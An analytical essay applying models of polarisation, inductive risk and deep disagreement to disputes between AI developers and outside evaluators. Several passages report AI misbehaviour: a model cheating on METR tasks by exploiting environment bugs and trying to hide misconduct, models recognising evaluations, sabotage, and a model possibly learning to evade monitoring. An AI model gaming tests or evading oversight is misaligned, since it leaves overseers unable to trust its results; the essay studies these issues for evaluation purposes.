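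To discount a result, an agent first decides how likely it is that the reported result really occurred. If d is the distance between the two agents' credences, p is the probability the agent gave to that result before hearing about it, and m is a number that sets how quickly agents become suspicious, then the agent's confidence in the report is

c = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

When the two agents hold the same view, d is 0 and c is 1, so the agent accepts the report completely. As the distance grows, c falls. Once d × m reaches 1, c equals p, and the agent learns nothing from the report. The agent's new credence is c times the credence it would have if the result were real, plus (1 − c) times the credence it would have if the result had not occurred.

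One of the paper's examples has two agents with credences of 0.6 and 0.3. The first tries B ten times and succeeds seven times, which raises its credence to 0.88. If the second agent fully trusted the report, its credence would rise to 0.68, and the gap would shrink from 0.3 to 0.2. But with m at 2, the formula gives the report a credibility of only about 0.46, so the second agent's credence rises to just 0.45. Both agents have moved in the right direction, but the gap has grown to 0.43. In the next round the second agent will be even more suspicious, and because its credence is below 0.5, it won't try B itself.

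Stable camps can form only if m is above 1. Distance can never exceed 1, so with a lower m, two agents always have some influence on each other, however far apart they are. At m = 1.1, an agent with a credence of 0.04 completely ignores evidence from one at 0.99. At m = 1, the agents always agree in the end, but they take two or three times as long as they would without discounting, and for much of that time the community can look permanently divided. O'Connor and Weatherall tried other formulas and got similar results whenever agents stopped listening beyond some distance.

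Across all the settings they tried, half of the simulations ended in stable camps, 40% in agreement on B and 10% in agreement on A. They warn against taking these percentages seriously, because the figures depend on which settings one includes. The direction of the effects is more informative. More suspicion produced more polarisation and left more agents with the false belief, while a larger advantage for B made polarisation less common. In a harsher version of the model, agents treat a report from a distant agent as evidence against what it appears to show, so the sceptics become ever more certain that B is worse instead of staying where they are.

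O'Connor and Weatherall think something like this happened among researchers studying Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. Some physicians believe the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics, so they treat patients for much longer. Most physicians think these patients have lasting damage or a different illness, and cite controlled trials in which longer treatment did not help. Both groups want patients to recover and can read the same papers. But many of the physicians who favor longer treatment think the others are influenced by industry, and many of the others think they are quacks.

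Discounting a source's evidence is sometimes right. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively shared misleading results about smoking, and scientists who trusted its output as much as anyone else's would have been worse off. In a related model, Holman and Bruner (2015) found that a community copes better with a permanently biased member if the others can learn to ignore it. The problem in *Scientific Polarization* comes from treating disagreement as a sign of unreliability. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest doubting sources whose data persistently differ from most other sources' data, whatever those sources conclude. That would be hard to do for a new AI model, since only one or two organisations may have tested it.

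The model is also more plausible for disputes where developers' and evaluators' confidence differs widely than for disputes over small risks. Estimates of a small risk are close together on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer at 1.3% and an evaluator at 13.6% are only 0.12 apart, so m would have to exceed 8 before they ignored each other, and the highest value in the simulations was 3. But if a developer were 90% confident that its monitoring catches sabotage and an evaluator were 30% confident, an m of 2 would be enough for each to disregard the other's results.

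A dispute over monitoring could also spread to other questions. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to agents with several beliefs, and examines how opinions on separate questions can become correlated even though the agents use evidence and want the truth. Discounting is one possible reason for the clusters of disagreement that Elga described. An evaluator that doubts a developer's data because the two disagree about monitoring may also learn less from the developer's data about training.

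### What a go-between can and cannot do

Hegselmann and Krause published a simpler model in 2002, in which agents do not gather evidence. Each agent has an opinion between 0 and 1, and in every round it adopts the average of all opinions within a set distance of its own. Unlike DeGroot's agents, it gives no weight to opinions farther away. O'Connor and Weatherall explain that the group reaches consensus if this distance is large enough, but splits into clusters that no longer affect each other if it is small.

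Two agents at 0.2 and 0.8 with a limit of 0.35 will never move. If a third joins at 0.5, the outer two each average their opinion with the newcomer's and move to 0.35 and 0.65. They are now within the limit of each other, so all three meet at 0.5 in the next round. O'Connor and Weatherall propose a similar remedy for the Lyme dispute, in which independent researchers would review the evidence and each camp might trust them more than it trusts the other. In the averaging model, however, the outcome shifts towards the mediator's opinion, whether or not that opinion is right. If the third agent had started at 0.45, the group would have settled below 0.5.

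In a 2006 version of the model, Hegselmann and Krause added a true answer that some or all of the agents feel pulled towards. The pull represents their ability to investigate for themselves. If every agent feels at least a slight pull, they all reach the truth eventually. In *Scientific Polarization*, by contrast, agents who seek the truth can stay divided forever, because the sceptics stop trying option B and everything they hear about it comes from people they have stopped believing. An evaluator therefore benefits from its own access to the AI model even when the developer is honest, since it never has to discount an experiment that it ran itself.

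### Looking for flaws in different places

Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that models like these miss the fact that in real disagreements people can often predict which way their own opinions will go. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is, and most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no view, but he could foresee that he would come to accept the distinction if he went to Oxford, even though his choice of university was no evidence about it. A researcher deciding between jobs at an AI developer and at an external evaluator might similarly be able to predict how reassuring they would come to find a clean test result in each job.

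Standard Bayesian reasoning doesn't allow this kind of predictable drift. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, which philosophers call Reflection. The evaluator in the example above meets this requirement. It expects a pass about 90% of the time, which would raise its estimate to 5.4%, and a failure about 10% of the time, which would lower it to 1.0%. The weighted average is exactly 5%, its current estimate. An outsider who already knew the model would pass could predict that the two parties would diverge, but neither party could. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst grants that standard models explain a good deal about polarisation but says they cannot explain predictable drift.

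His own explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that a person can't be sure how to interpret. For example, someone sees a few letters with gaps between them and has to judge whether any word fits. Finding a word settles the question, but if they don't find one, they can't tell whether there is none or they missed it, so their confidence that a word fits drops only slightly. If half of the puzzles have a solution and the person finds half of those solutions, they become certain on a quarter of the puzzles. If their confidence on the rest drops only from 50% to 45%, their average confidence rises to about 59%. Over many puzzles, they will predictably come to believe that more than half have solutions.

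The obvious objection is that this person has made a mistake. A standard Bayesian who knew how often they missed solutions would drop to 33% after a failed search, and their average confidence would stay at 50%. Dorst replies that people with ambiguous evidence often should doubt whether they have responded to it correctly, and that the standard view doesn't allow for such doubt. He proves that, once it is allowed, people can update in ways that they can expect to make them more accurate and that don't expose them to a guaranteed loss from any set of bets, but that still lead to predictable polarisation over time. The reply is most persuasive where people can't learn how good their searches are. It would be weaker for an organisation that planted known errors in some documents and counted how many its reviewers caught.

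The same imbalance arises when people check arguments. Finding a flaw in a study is clear evidence against it, while failing to find one might only mean that the reader didn't look hard enough. Dorst told MIT News that people "selectively look for flaws in different places". This fits the 1979 experiment, where the groups split after they had read the methods. A developer's staff may spend days on an evaluator's alarming transcript and find that the test setup caused the behaviour, while the evaluator's staff spend that time on the developer's clean logs and find gaps in them. Both findings could be correct, but if each side keeps checking only the other's work, the developer will accumulate reasons for confidence and the evaluator reasons for worry. Each side could reduce the effect by also asking its staff to look for flaws in the evidence that supports its own view.

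### From simulated agents to organisations

An agent in these models has one credence per question and one rule for changing it. A company has employees who disagree, and lawyers and executives who influence what it publishes, so its stated risk estimate might stay the same after most of its safety researchers have changed their minds. The agents in *Scientific Polarization* also share goals, whereas a developer earns money from a release and an evaluator does not. O'Connor and Weatherall call their models highly idealised and claim only to show how a split can arise in principle. Nobody has measured m for a developer and an evaluator, or shown that their suspicion depends on the distance between their views rather than on, say, past experience of missing data.

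A lasting disagreement between two organisations could therefore have several causes, each with a different remedy. If the parties disagree about how well a test works, a measurement they design together should change both their estimates. If they distrust each other's data, the measurement won't help unless both take part in it or someone they both trust carries it out. One sign of such distrust would be an evaluator changing its estimate more when a finding comes from another evaluator than when the same finding comes from the developer. If the cause is selective checking, the two sides' estimates should move closer together after each side criticises its own evidence.

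## Can discussion settle a dispute over how much risk or evidence is enough?

A developer and an evaluator could trust each other's data, read every test the same way and still disagree about releasing a model. Both might put the risk at 1%, but only one of them might think that is low enough. Discussion is less likely to settle this disagreement than one about what a model did, but it can still help because each side's idea of "low enough" depends partly on facts.

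### The cost of being wrong

Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid deciding which mistakes would be worse. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so whoever accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the claim that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

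The chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is its inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, takes the term from the philosopher Carl Hempel. He pointed out that a rule for accepting hypotheses can turn out right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and that nobody can choose a sensible rule without saying how good or bad each outcome would be. For a release decision, let H be the cost of the harm and D the cost of a needless delay:

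| | The model is safe | The model would cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Release it** | no loss | H |
| **Hold it back** | D | no loss |

If p is the probability that the model would cause serious harm, releasing it has an expected cost of p × H, and holding it back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Releasing is the cheaper choice when pH is less than (1 − p)D, which means when p is below

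p* = D/(D + H)

Suppose a developer and an evaluator both estimate p at 1%. The developer thinks the harm would be 50 times as bad as a needless delay, so its threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The evaluator thinks it would be 500 times as bad, so its threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%. If a needless delay is a loss of one unit, both put the expected loss from holding back at 0.99. The developer puts the expected loss from releasing at 0.5, and the evaluator puts it at 5. So the developer releases a model that the evaluator would hold back, although they agree about everything the tests measured.

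The developer and the evaluator disagree about the decision only while their shared estimate lies between the two thresholds. Above 2% both would hold the model back, and below 0.2% both would release it. New evidence can therefore end the dispute without changing anyone's values. Starting from 1%, the developer would change its mind after seeing evidence that a harmful model is about twice as likely to produce as a safe one. The evaluator would need evidence that a safe model is about five times as likely to produce as a harmful one. Evidence that strong is hard to get from tests that a model may recognise. If a misaligned model passes a test 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, the evaluator would need eight independent passes.

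The ratio of D to H also mixes values with facts. Developers often argue that if they wait, a less careful rival will take the lead. Suppose both sides put the harm at 500 units and the delay itself at one, but the developer believes that waiting would raise the chance of a rival causing an equally bad harm by two percentage points. This adds 10 units to the expected loss from holding back, whether or not the developer's own model is safe. Releasing then has the lower expected loss when 500p is less than 10 + (1 − p), or when p is below about 2.2%. The developer ends up with nearly the same threshold as before, even though it cares about the harm exactly as much as the evaluator does. The two sides now disagree about how rivals would behave, and they can exchange evidence about that. The developer has an interest in believing that rivals are careless, so the evaluator could reasonably ask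 for that evidence.

Such a conversation would probably not close the whole gap. A developer bears the losses from a delay itself, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no say in the decision. An evaluator loses little when a release slips, but could lose its reputation over a danger it missed. Each therefore has a reason to choose the ratio that limits its own losses. The formula also assumes that people can trade any harm off against any other. Someone who believes a private company has no right to expose the public to a catastrophe will reject that tradeoff at any ratio. Real decisions are also less final than the formula implies, since a developer can release a model to a few customers first or wait a month for another test.

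### Can evaluators just report the risk?

An evaluator might try to stay out of the argument by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to the developer or a government. Rudner considered the same proposal for scientists and replied that anyone who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is, so they must again decide how sure to be. This reply isn't very convincing, because a person can be 1% confident of something without first accepting a further claim about their own confidence.

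Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. The defence rests partly on the form in which advisers have to communicate their results. Somebody had to decide, for example, which probabilities count as "very low but not negligible", a phrase Anthropic used, and a person who dreaded the harm more might have chosen different words for the same number.

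Douglas has a more practical objection to leaving the consequences to whoever uses the science. Scientists make many choices before they reach a conclusion, and the people who act on it never hear about most of them. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, for two years. Regulators relied heavily on the number of female rats with liver tumours. A pathologist reclassified the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each evaluation produced different numbers. The seven could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they voted and called four votes a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their recount.

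A pathologist will understate the danger of dioxins by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling them all malignant. Scientists can often reduce this problem by not telling the pathologist which animals received the chemical. That did not fully work here, because at the higher doses the slides also showed liver damage that an expert would recognise as a sign of exposure.

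People who review transcripts of an AI model face similar borderline cases. When a model does a job badly, it may be clumsy or sabotaging the work. If a developer's staff usually assume clumsiness and an evaluator's staff usually assume sabotage, they will report different rates of sabotage from the same transcripts. An evaluator that treats every unclear case as dangerous and then applies a strict risk threshold has counted its caution twice. So before two organisations argue about whether 1% is acceptable, they should find out whether either has already built a safety margin into that figure.

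The size of a study matters too. The Dow toxicologists had about 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, so finding no effect at the lowest dose did not show that it was safe. Similarly, if a model sabotages nothing in 150 independent runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its sabotage rate is below about 2%. Ruling out a rate above 0.2% with the same confidence takes about 1,500 runs with no sabotage. A stricter standard therefore takes more time and computing, and the developer often controls how much of both the evaluator gets.

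### How a scoring rule changed one result

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how a choice about error can determine a result. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it treats the model's cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
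|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The rule also changes how the model ranks against others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR had measured Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so at 270 hours GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or longer. Estimates in this range therefore rest on very few tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

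None of the rules for scoring cheating is simply correct. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model, because it may also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. A customer who wants to hand over week-long projects should worry more about overestimating the model, while someone asking whether it could be dangerous should worry more about underestimating it.

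METR published all three figures and relied on other evidence, including the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Publishing the result under every plausible scoring rule is a good response to this kind of uncertainty, because readers with different priorities can use the same data. But a release decision may require a single number. If a company's policy sets a limit at some time horizon, somebody has to choose the scoring rule, preferably before anyone knows which side each rule favours.

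### Shared conventions about error

Scientists routinely rely on strangers' results, even though every result depends on choices about how much risk or evidence is enough. *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* (Wilholt, 2015) explains how they manage this, first arguing that there is usually no such thing as the most reliable method. For example, 80 million people might be screened for HIV when 40,000 carry the virus. A rapid test that catches every infection but wrongly flags 0.3% of healthy people makes about 240,000 mistakes, so it is right 99.7% of the time. A useless test that always comes back negative makes only 40,000 mistakes, so it is right 99.95% of the time.

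Similarly, UK AISI's automated sabotage graders raised false alarms, all of which a grader that never flagged a transcript would have avoided.

Wilholt describes a method by three properties: how reliable its positive results are, how reliable its negative results are, and its power, meaning how often it gives a definite result for a given amount of effort. Improving one usually makes another worse. The right balance depends on how much a correct answer is worth and how bad each kind of mistake would be, so the aim of finding the truth cannot settle it.

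Individual scientists would strike this balance differently, and their colleagues would struggle to guess how. Research communities solve the problem with conventions. In many fields, for example, researchers call a result statistically significant only if chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance, which makes it harder for unwelcome results to go unreported. Wilholt argues that trust depends most on everyone keeping to the same limits, and that different limits could serve this purpose. A reader can then rely on a result without knowing what its author cares about. Wilholt's *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) draws the related conclusion that, in the ideal case, trusting someone's research includes relying on them to have the right attitude towards its consequences.

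AI evaluation has few conventions of this kind, and Apollo and UK AISI responded differently to signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In Wilholt's terms, Apollo gave up power when it declined to give a formal assessment, and UK AISI accepted more risk of error to report findings. Both choices are defensible, but a developer that receives a refusal from one evaluator and a reassuring report from another can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the evaluators' attitudes to error.

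Without a convention, developers and evaluators have to state their choices case by case. Wilholt thinks this would be too cumbersome for science as a whole, but it looks manageable for a handful of developers and a few dozen evaluators. Before testing, they could write down how many runs they will do, how they will score cheating and what will count as sabotage. Agreeing on a scoring rule becomes much harder once the results are in, because each side can see which rule would help its case.

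Developers and evaluators would not have to choose the same standards. Wilholt allows for a more cautious kind of reliance on people with different standards, provided those standards are predictable. If an evaluator knows that a developer calls a risk "low" whenever it is under 2%, the word is useful even if the evaluator would have drawn the line at 0.2%. This limited trust would not require agreement about acceptable risk, but it would fail if the developer quietly moved the line when a model came close to it.

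*The Limits of Conventional Justification* argues that when a convention suits an industry, the industry's influence can hinder improvements to the convention, even after research has shown that it works badly. The paper proposes treating conventions as provisional and continuing to test them. This concern applies to AI because evaluators depend on developers for access and so have a reason to accept standards that developers find comfortable. For example, a rule that 150 clean runs are enough would make cooperation easier, but about three times out of four it would miss a model that sabotages one job in 500.

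### Are some disagreements too deep for argument?

Some philosophers doubt that argument can settle every dispute. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, Fogelin (1985) says that argument works only against a background of shared beliefs, preferences and ways of settling questions. Two baseball fans can settle how many triples a player hit because both accept the record book. A deep disagreement comes from a clash between background commitments, which Fogelin calls framework propositions. The parties may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, and may agree on all the ordinary facts. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such a dispute, because the parties lack the shared background that argument requires.

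Fogelin's main example is affirmative action. Opponents of quotas point out that some people who benefit from them never suffered discrimination, and some who are disadvantaged by them never gained from discrimination. Supporters can accept this and reply that one group wronged another, so the wronged group has a claim to redress. According to Fogelin, the two sides disagree about whether groups can have moral claims at all, and historical or statistical evidence won't settle that. He doesn't say that such disputes are common, and he notes that a heated or stubborn disagreement need not be a deep one.

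In *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking* (2005), Feldman replies that people can resolve a disagreement without settling the issue. Suppose two people find that equally good encyclopedias name different winners of the 1955 World Series. Until they have a reason to prefer one source, both should suspend judgement, which ends their disagreement. Feldman thinks the same applies to framework propositions. A person's total evidence either supports a proposition, counts against it or is neutral, and two people who compare their evidence should end up with the same attitude.

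Feldman's reply works better for beliefs than for decisions. A developer and an evaluator could both suspend judgement about whether a model is misaligned, but the developer must still either release it or not. If the developer holds the model back while it thinks, the evaluator gets what it wanted. Fogelin adds in a closing note that deep disagreements can also come from different preferences. An evaluator who considers the harm 500 times as bad as a delay may simply have different preferences from a developer who considers it 50 times as bad.

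Some readings of Fogelin are less pessimistic. The philosopher Larry Wright separates Fogelin's modest claim, that argument cannot resolve some disputes, from his more radical claim that nothing rational can. Henderson (2020) points to a reading on which Fogelin is mainly concerned with the role of common ground in argument. On either reading, two organisations at an impasse might do better to build common ground, perhaps by running an experiment together, than to repeat their arguments.

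Lynch (2010), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, considers people who want the truth but disagree about how to find it. If each side can defend its basic method only by using that method, neither can give the other a reason it would recognise. Lynch suggests they look for practical reasons instead, by playing a hypothetical game in which they decide which methods a society should officially rely on. Lagewaard (2021) compares this game to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. *Choosing epistemic methods* (2013), a blog post about the game, explains that players may use whatever methods they already have when they choose. Lynch expects them to favour methods that people can repeat, adapt to new problems, judge in public and use without belonging to a small group.

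AI developers are well placed to judge what evidence a bystander would want, because each is a bystander when its rivals release a model. A developer could ask what evidence it would want from a competitor before a release, and then accept the same demand for its own. It would probably not accept a competitor's private assurance that its logs show no problems. A public, repeatable test has its own weakness, because a developer can train its model to pass it, or a model can learn to recognise it. Developers and evaluators may therefore need to agree on a public testing procedure while keeping the individual tasks secret.

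### Do developers and evaluators disagree this deeply?

Following Lynch, *The Problem of Deep Disagreement* treats a disagreement as deep when people differ about how to get evidence and have no way to settle that question independently of the dispute. Most disputes between developers and evaluators are not deep in this sense. For example, the two sides can try a test on models with hidden aims to investigate whether a misaligned model would pass it. Whether such models are good stand-ins is harder to check, but both sides could still name experiments that would provide relevant evidence.

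METR's comments on GPT-5.6 Sol come closer to a deep disagreement. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported overt misbehaviour, including cheating and attempts to hide misconduct, but said a future model with far fewer visible problems could worry it more, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer could fairly complain that it can't satisfy an evaluator that is reassured by bad behaviour and alarmed by good behaviour. However, the deep internal access that METR says it would need could resolve this concern. If a developer refused that access, the dispute would remain open because evidence was missing, even though the two sides had plenty of common ground.

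Disputes over risk thresholds are better candidates for deep disagreement. Suppose a developer believes it is acceptable to impose a small risk on the public if the expected benefits are larger, while an evaluator believes nobody may impose a risk of catastrophe without the public's consent. They could agree on the probability and severity of every harm and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable. No test of the model would settle this because, like Fogelin's example, it is a disagreement about who has moral claims on whom.

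Even so, the two sides would have more to discuss. They could ask whether the developer accepts the same reasoning when a rival uses it, or whether the evaluator objects equally to other industries that put bystanders at risk. They could also agree on who should decide, such as a legislature or regulator, while still disagreeing about what the decision should be. Many disputes that sound like a clash of principles are probably also about rivals, test methods or the length of a delay. Nobody will know how much the parties disagree on principle until they have worked through those other issues.

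### Criticism without consensus

If some disagreements will last, how the parties criticise each other matters more. Philosopher Helen Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) sets out four conditions under which criticism improves a community's beliefs. Without them, an apparent consensus may only show who had the power to end the discussion. Her conditions do not require critics and the people they criticise to agree.

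A community first needs recognised venues where people can publish criticism and expect others to take it about as seriously as the original work. AI evaluators must therefore be able to publish objections to a developer's claims where the developer's audience will see them. METR posts its reviews on its own website, but criticism can arrive late. According to METR's updates page, its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. A developer with the right to block publication can prevent criticism from appearing at all, as OpenAI could have done with any criticism of GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information.

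Longino also requires uptake, meaning that people change their views over time in response to criticism rather than merely tolerate it. A developer shows uptake when it reruns an experiment or revises an estimate. METR's summary of its recommendations on gpt-oss, a set of models OpenAI released for anyone to download, also covers what OpenAI did in response. Evaluators likewise have a duty to drop an objection once a developer has answered it. A lack of uptake can be hard to notice if a developer adopts the easy suggestions but only thanks the evaluator for the difficult ones. Timing also matters, because criticism that arrives the day before a release can hardly affect the decision.

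Critics and those they criticise need public standards that both can appeal to, because without them criticism only expresses a preference. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. This gave the two organisations a common question, although OpenAI wrote the standard and can rewrite it. Longino expects communities to criticise their standards too, so an evaluator should be free to say both that a model meets the developer's threshold and that the threshold is too lax. A public standard can still leave the disputed part open. If it limits what a model may be able to do but doesn't specify how many tests to run or how to score cheating, the disagreement shifts to those questions.

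Her last condition, tempered equality of intellectual authority, is the hardest for developers and evaluators to meet. It requires that people win arguments because their reasons are good, not because they have more money or power. The equality is "tempered" because someone who knows more about a question may deserve more attention on it. A developer's staff usually know more about their own model, but the developer also decides who may test it and for how long. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That money can pay for researchers, but it can't oblige a company to give them access. A law guaranteeing access would do more for equality, as would an agreement that the developer can't end because it dislikes a report.

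### Trading without a common outlook

People can also work together while understanding the work differently. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison studied how theorists, experimenters and engineers cooperated in twentieth-century physics despite having different training and different ideas of a good result. He compared them to peoples with different cultures who can agree on how to exchange goods even if the goods mean different things to each group. Galison called the settings where this happens trading zones, and noticed that the groups develop simplified shared languages, like the pidgins that traders use. For example, while working on radar during the Second World War, the physicist Julian Schwinger learned to express his results about electromagnetic fields as the kind of circuits that engineers used in their designs, so the engineers could use the results without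 learning all the theory behind them.

METR's exercises against the internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI are an example of such a trade. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A developer may want this information to protect its business, while the evaluator wants to know whether monitoring would catch a misaligned model. They can agree that a particular weakness exists and needs fixing without agreeing on how likely misalignment is. The trade works only if the developer offers real access, the evaluator provides findings the developer couldn't easily get by itself, and both keep their confidentiality promises.

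Trading zones can fail when one side has most of the goods. A developer that can choose among several evaluators may get its vulnerabilities found while offering very little access in return. Shared language can also hide a disagreement. Both sides may use the phrase "time horizon", but a developer might take it as a measure of useful work and an evaluator as a measure of danger, and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol showed that these can call for different scoring rules. The two sides may also trade information about specific weaknesses without ever discussing whether the company should release the model at all. A developer could fix everything an evaluator found, and both could be pleased with the exchange, without either changing its view of acceptable risk.

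### Documents that serve both sides

Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described a related idea in a 1989 study of a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment, amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to be paid. They cooperated through specimens, maps and standard forms, which Star and Griesemer called boundary objects. Each group could use these objects for its own purposes, but they stayed recognisably the same as they passed between groups. A trapper could record where and when he had caught an animal without caring about the director's theories.

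Risk reports can work in the same way. A developer may use one to justify a release, an evaluator may look for flaws in its argument, and a government may use it to decide which questions to ask. Standard questionnaires, such as the one OpenAI answered for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, resemble the museum's forms even more closely. METR's graded lists of issues and its assurance checklist could serve a similar purpose, since a developer can respond to each item without accepting the evaluator's overall view.

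A boundary object has to be precise enough that both sides are discussing the same thing. If a developer redacts the passages that contain a report's argument, the evaluator and the public effectively no longer have the same report. A form can also leave out the most important information. The trappers' forms would have been of little use to the director without a space for the location, and a questionnaire about a model's capabilities may have no space for the developer's incentives.

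Vague wording makes a document easier for everyone to accept, but it can also hide disagreement. Suppose a developer would release a model if the probability of harm were no more than 2%, while an evaluator would set the limit at 0.2%. Both could sign a statement that the risk is "very low", and an outsider might think they agreed. They could avoid this by each recording their estimate of the probability of harm, the highest probability at which they would release the model, and the evidence that would change either number. If both estimated the probability at 1%, they would still disagree about the release, but readers could see that they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable and not about how risky the model is.

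## What happens when people who disagree are brought together in experiments?

Since the 1930s, researchers have brought members of opposed groups together in experiments. Most of these experiments measured how people felt about each other, which bears on trust. Fewer measured people's beliefs about a disputed question before and after they discussed it. The experiments most similar to contact between AI developers and external evaluators are two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. In both, people with opposing views spent weeks or months arguing about the risks of AI.

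### Contact and prejudice

In *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954), the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis, which holds that people become less prejudiced against a group when they meet its members. Allport knew that some contact only confirms an existing hierarchy, so he expected contact to work best under four conditions: the groups have equal status in the situation, they share goals, they cooperate to reach them, and law, custom or the authorities support the contact.

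AI evaluation meets some of these conditions better than others. Developers and evaluators cooperate on tests, and both want to avoid a catastrophe. But the developer also wants to release its model and controls the evaluator's access, and no law requires the contact.

Allport's conditions may matter less than he thought. *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies and found that contact typically reduces people's prejudice, even towards group members they had not met. The benefits also appeared in studies that did not claim to meet the four conditions. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) gives the average effect as 0.43 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, an effect of that size would raise the share of tolerant answers from 50% to about 71%.

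However, only 5% of those studies assigned people to contact at random. In the rest, people with little prejudice may have been more willing to meet the other group. Paluck, Green and Green, in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* (2019), therefore looked for experiments that assigned contact randomly and measured its effects at least a day after it began. They found 27. The average effect was still 0.39, but the least precise studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that some disappointing results were never published. In the three studies whose researchers had published an analysis plan in advance, the average was 0.016, almost zero. Paluck, Green and Green concluded that the evidence did not yet settle whether contact reduces prejudice.

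Lowe had more such studies to draw on and collected 41 experiments, with 39,623 participants, in which the researchers had registered their main outcomes before analysing them. Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people giving one answer to a yes-or-no question from 50% to 54%. In-person programmes that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the others. But when researchers varied one condition within an experiment, contact tended to work better if that condition was met, so the conditions may help without being enough to produce a large effect.

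Lowe also found that contact improved people's behaviour and attitudes towards those they had met more than towards the group as a whole. For her 2020 experiment in Iraq, for example, Salma Mousa organised amateur football leagues for Christians displaced by Islamic State, and randomly assigned players to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim members. Christians with Muslim team-mates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, to sign up for a mixed team the next season, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not substantially more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not change consistently.

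Prejudiced people judge others by their group, and meeting members of that group can show them that they were wrong. In a professional disagreement about whether a model is safe, however, either the developer or the evaluator may be right, and getting on better gives neither any evidence about the model. An evaluator that lowers its risk estimate because it has come to like the developer's staff has made a mistake, even though contact experiments aim to produce such warmer feelings.

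The contact experiments are therefore evidence about trust, but they provide little evidence about whether contact brings people's views closer together. They suggest that the trust will be modest and limited to the people in contact. An evaluator might come to rely on the safety researchers it talks to every week while remaining wary of the executives who decide on releases, and it could lose much of that trust when two or three of those researchers change jobs. Trust in one developer is also unlikely to extend to its rivals.

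### Groups that agree and groups that don't

Mixing people sometimes looks helpful only because keeping them apart does harm. Paluck, Green and Green describe an experiment in which Scacco and Warren (2018) gave young Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria 16 weeks of computer training. Men in mixed classes discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but their prejudice did not fall. The difference in discrimination arose because men in the single-religion classes discriminated more than men who had taken no class.

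David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie found something similar with political opinions in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and divided them into small groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and tried to agree on a position on each. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after the discussions. On all three subjects, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

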